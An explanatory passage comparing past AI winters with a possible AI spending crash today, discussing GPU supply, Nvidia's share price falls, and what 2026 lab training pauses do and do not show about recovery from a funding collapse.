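The AI winters that began in the mid-1970s and late 1980s, when funders lost faith in the field, are a poor guide to a crash today. AI funding then paid mostly for researchers, and computers kept getting cheaper because other industries bought them. When neural networks broke through in image recognition in 2012, they ran on graphics chips designed for video games, a kind of overhang that another industry had paid for. If AI spending collapsed now, no other industry would buy nearly as many data-center GPUs, and chip designers would have less money for the next generation.

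Falls in share prices alone have done little harm. According to Todd, Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022 and more than 50% in both 2018 and 2020, yet its AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. AI data centers didn't depend on borrowing in those years as they do now, so these cases show that investment can survive a stock-market fall, but not what would happen if lenders withdrew.

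In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in some of their training because of safety concerns, while companies went on building data centers. Colossus 2, for example, added about 0.4 gigawatts between August and late November. A crash would stop both training and construction. A lab whose compute quadruples every year has about 12% more after a month's pause, so it can use the new hardware to make up part of the delay if it can still release its next model close to the original date.

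Outsiders will find that hard to check, because they don't know the original dates and a paused lab can put its chips to other uses. The labs also kept their staff, customers and investors during the pauses. The pauses can show how quickly a well-funded lab recovers from an interruption, which is the position a strong lab would be in if a crash bankrupted only its weaker rivals. They provide very little evidence about a crash in which the strong labs run out of money too.
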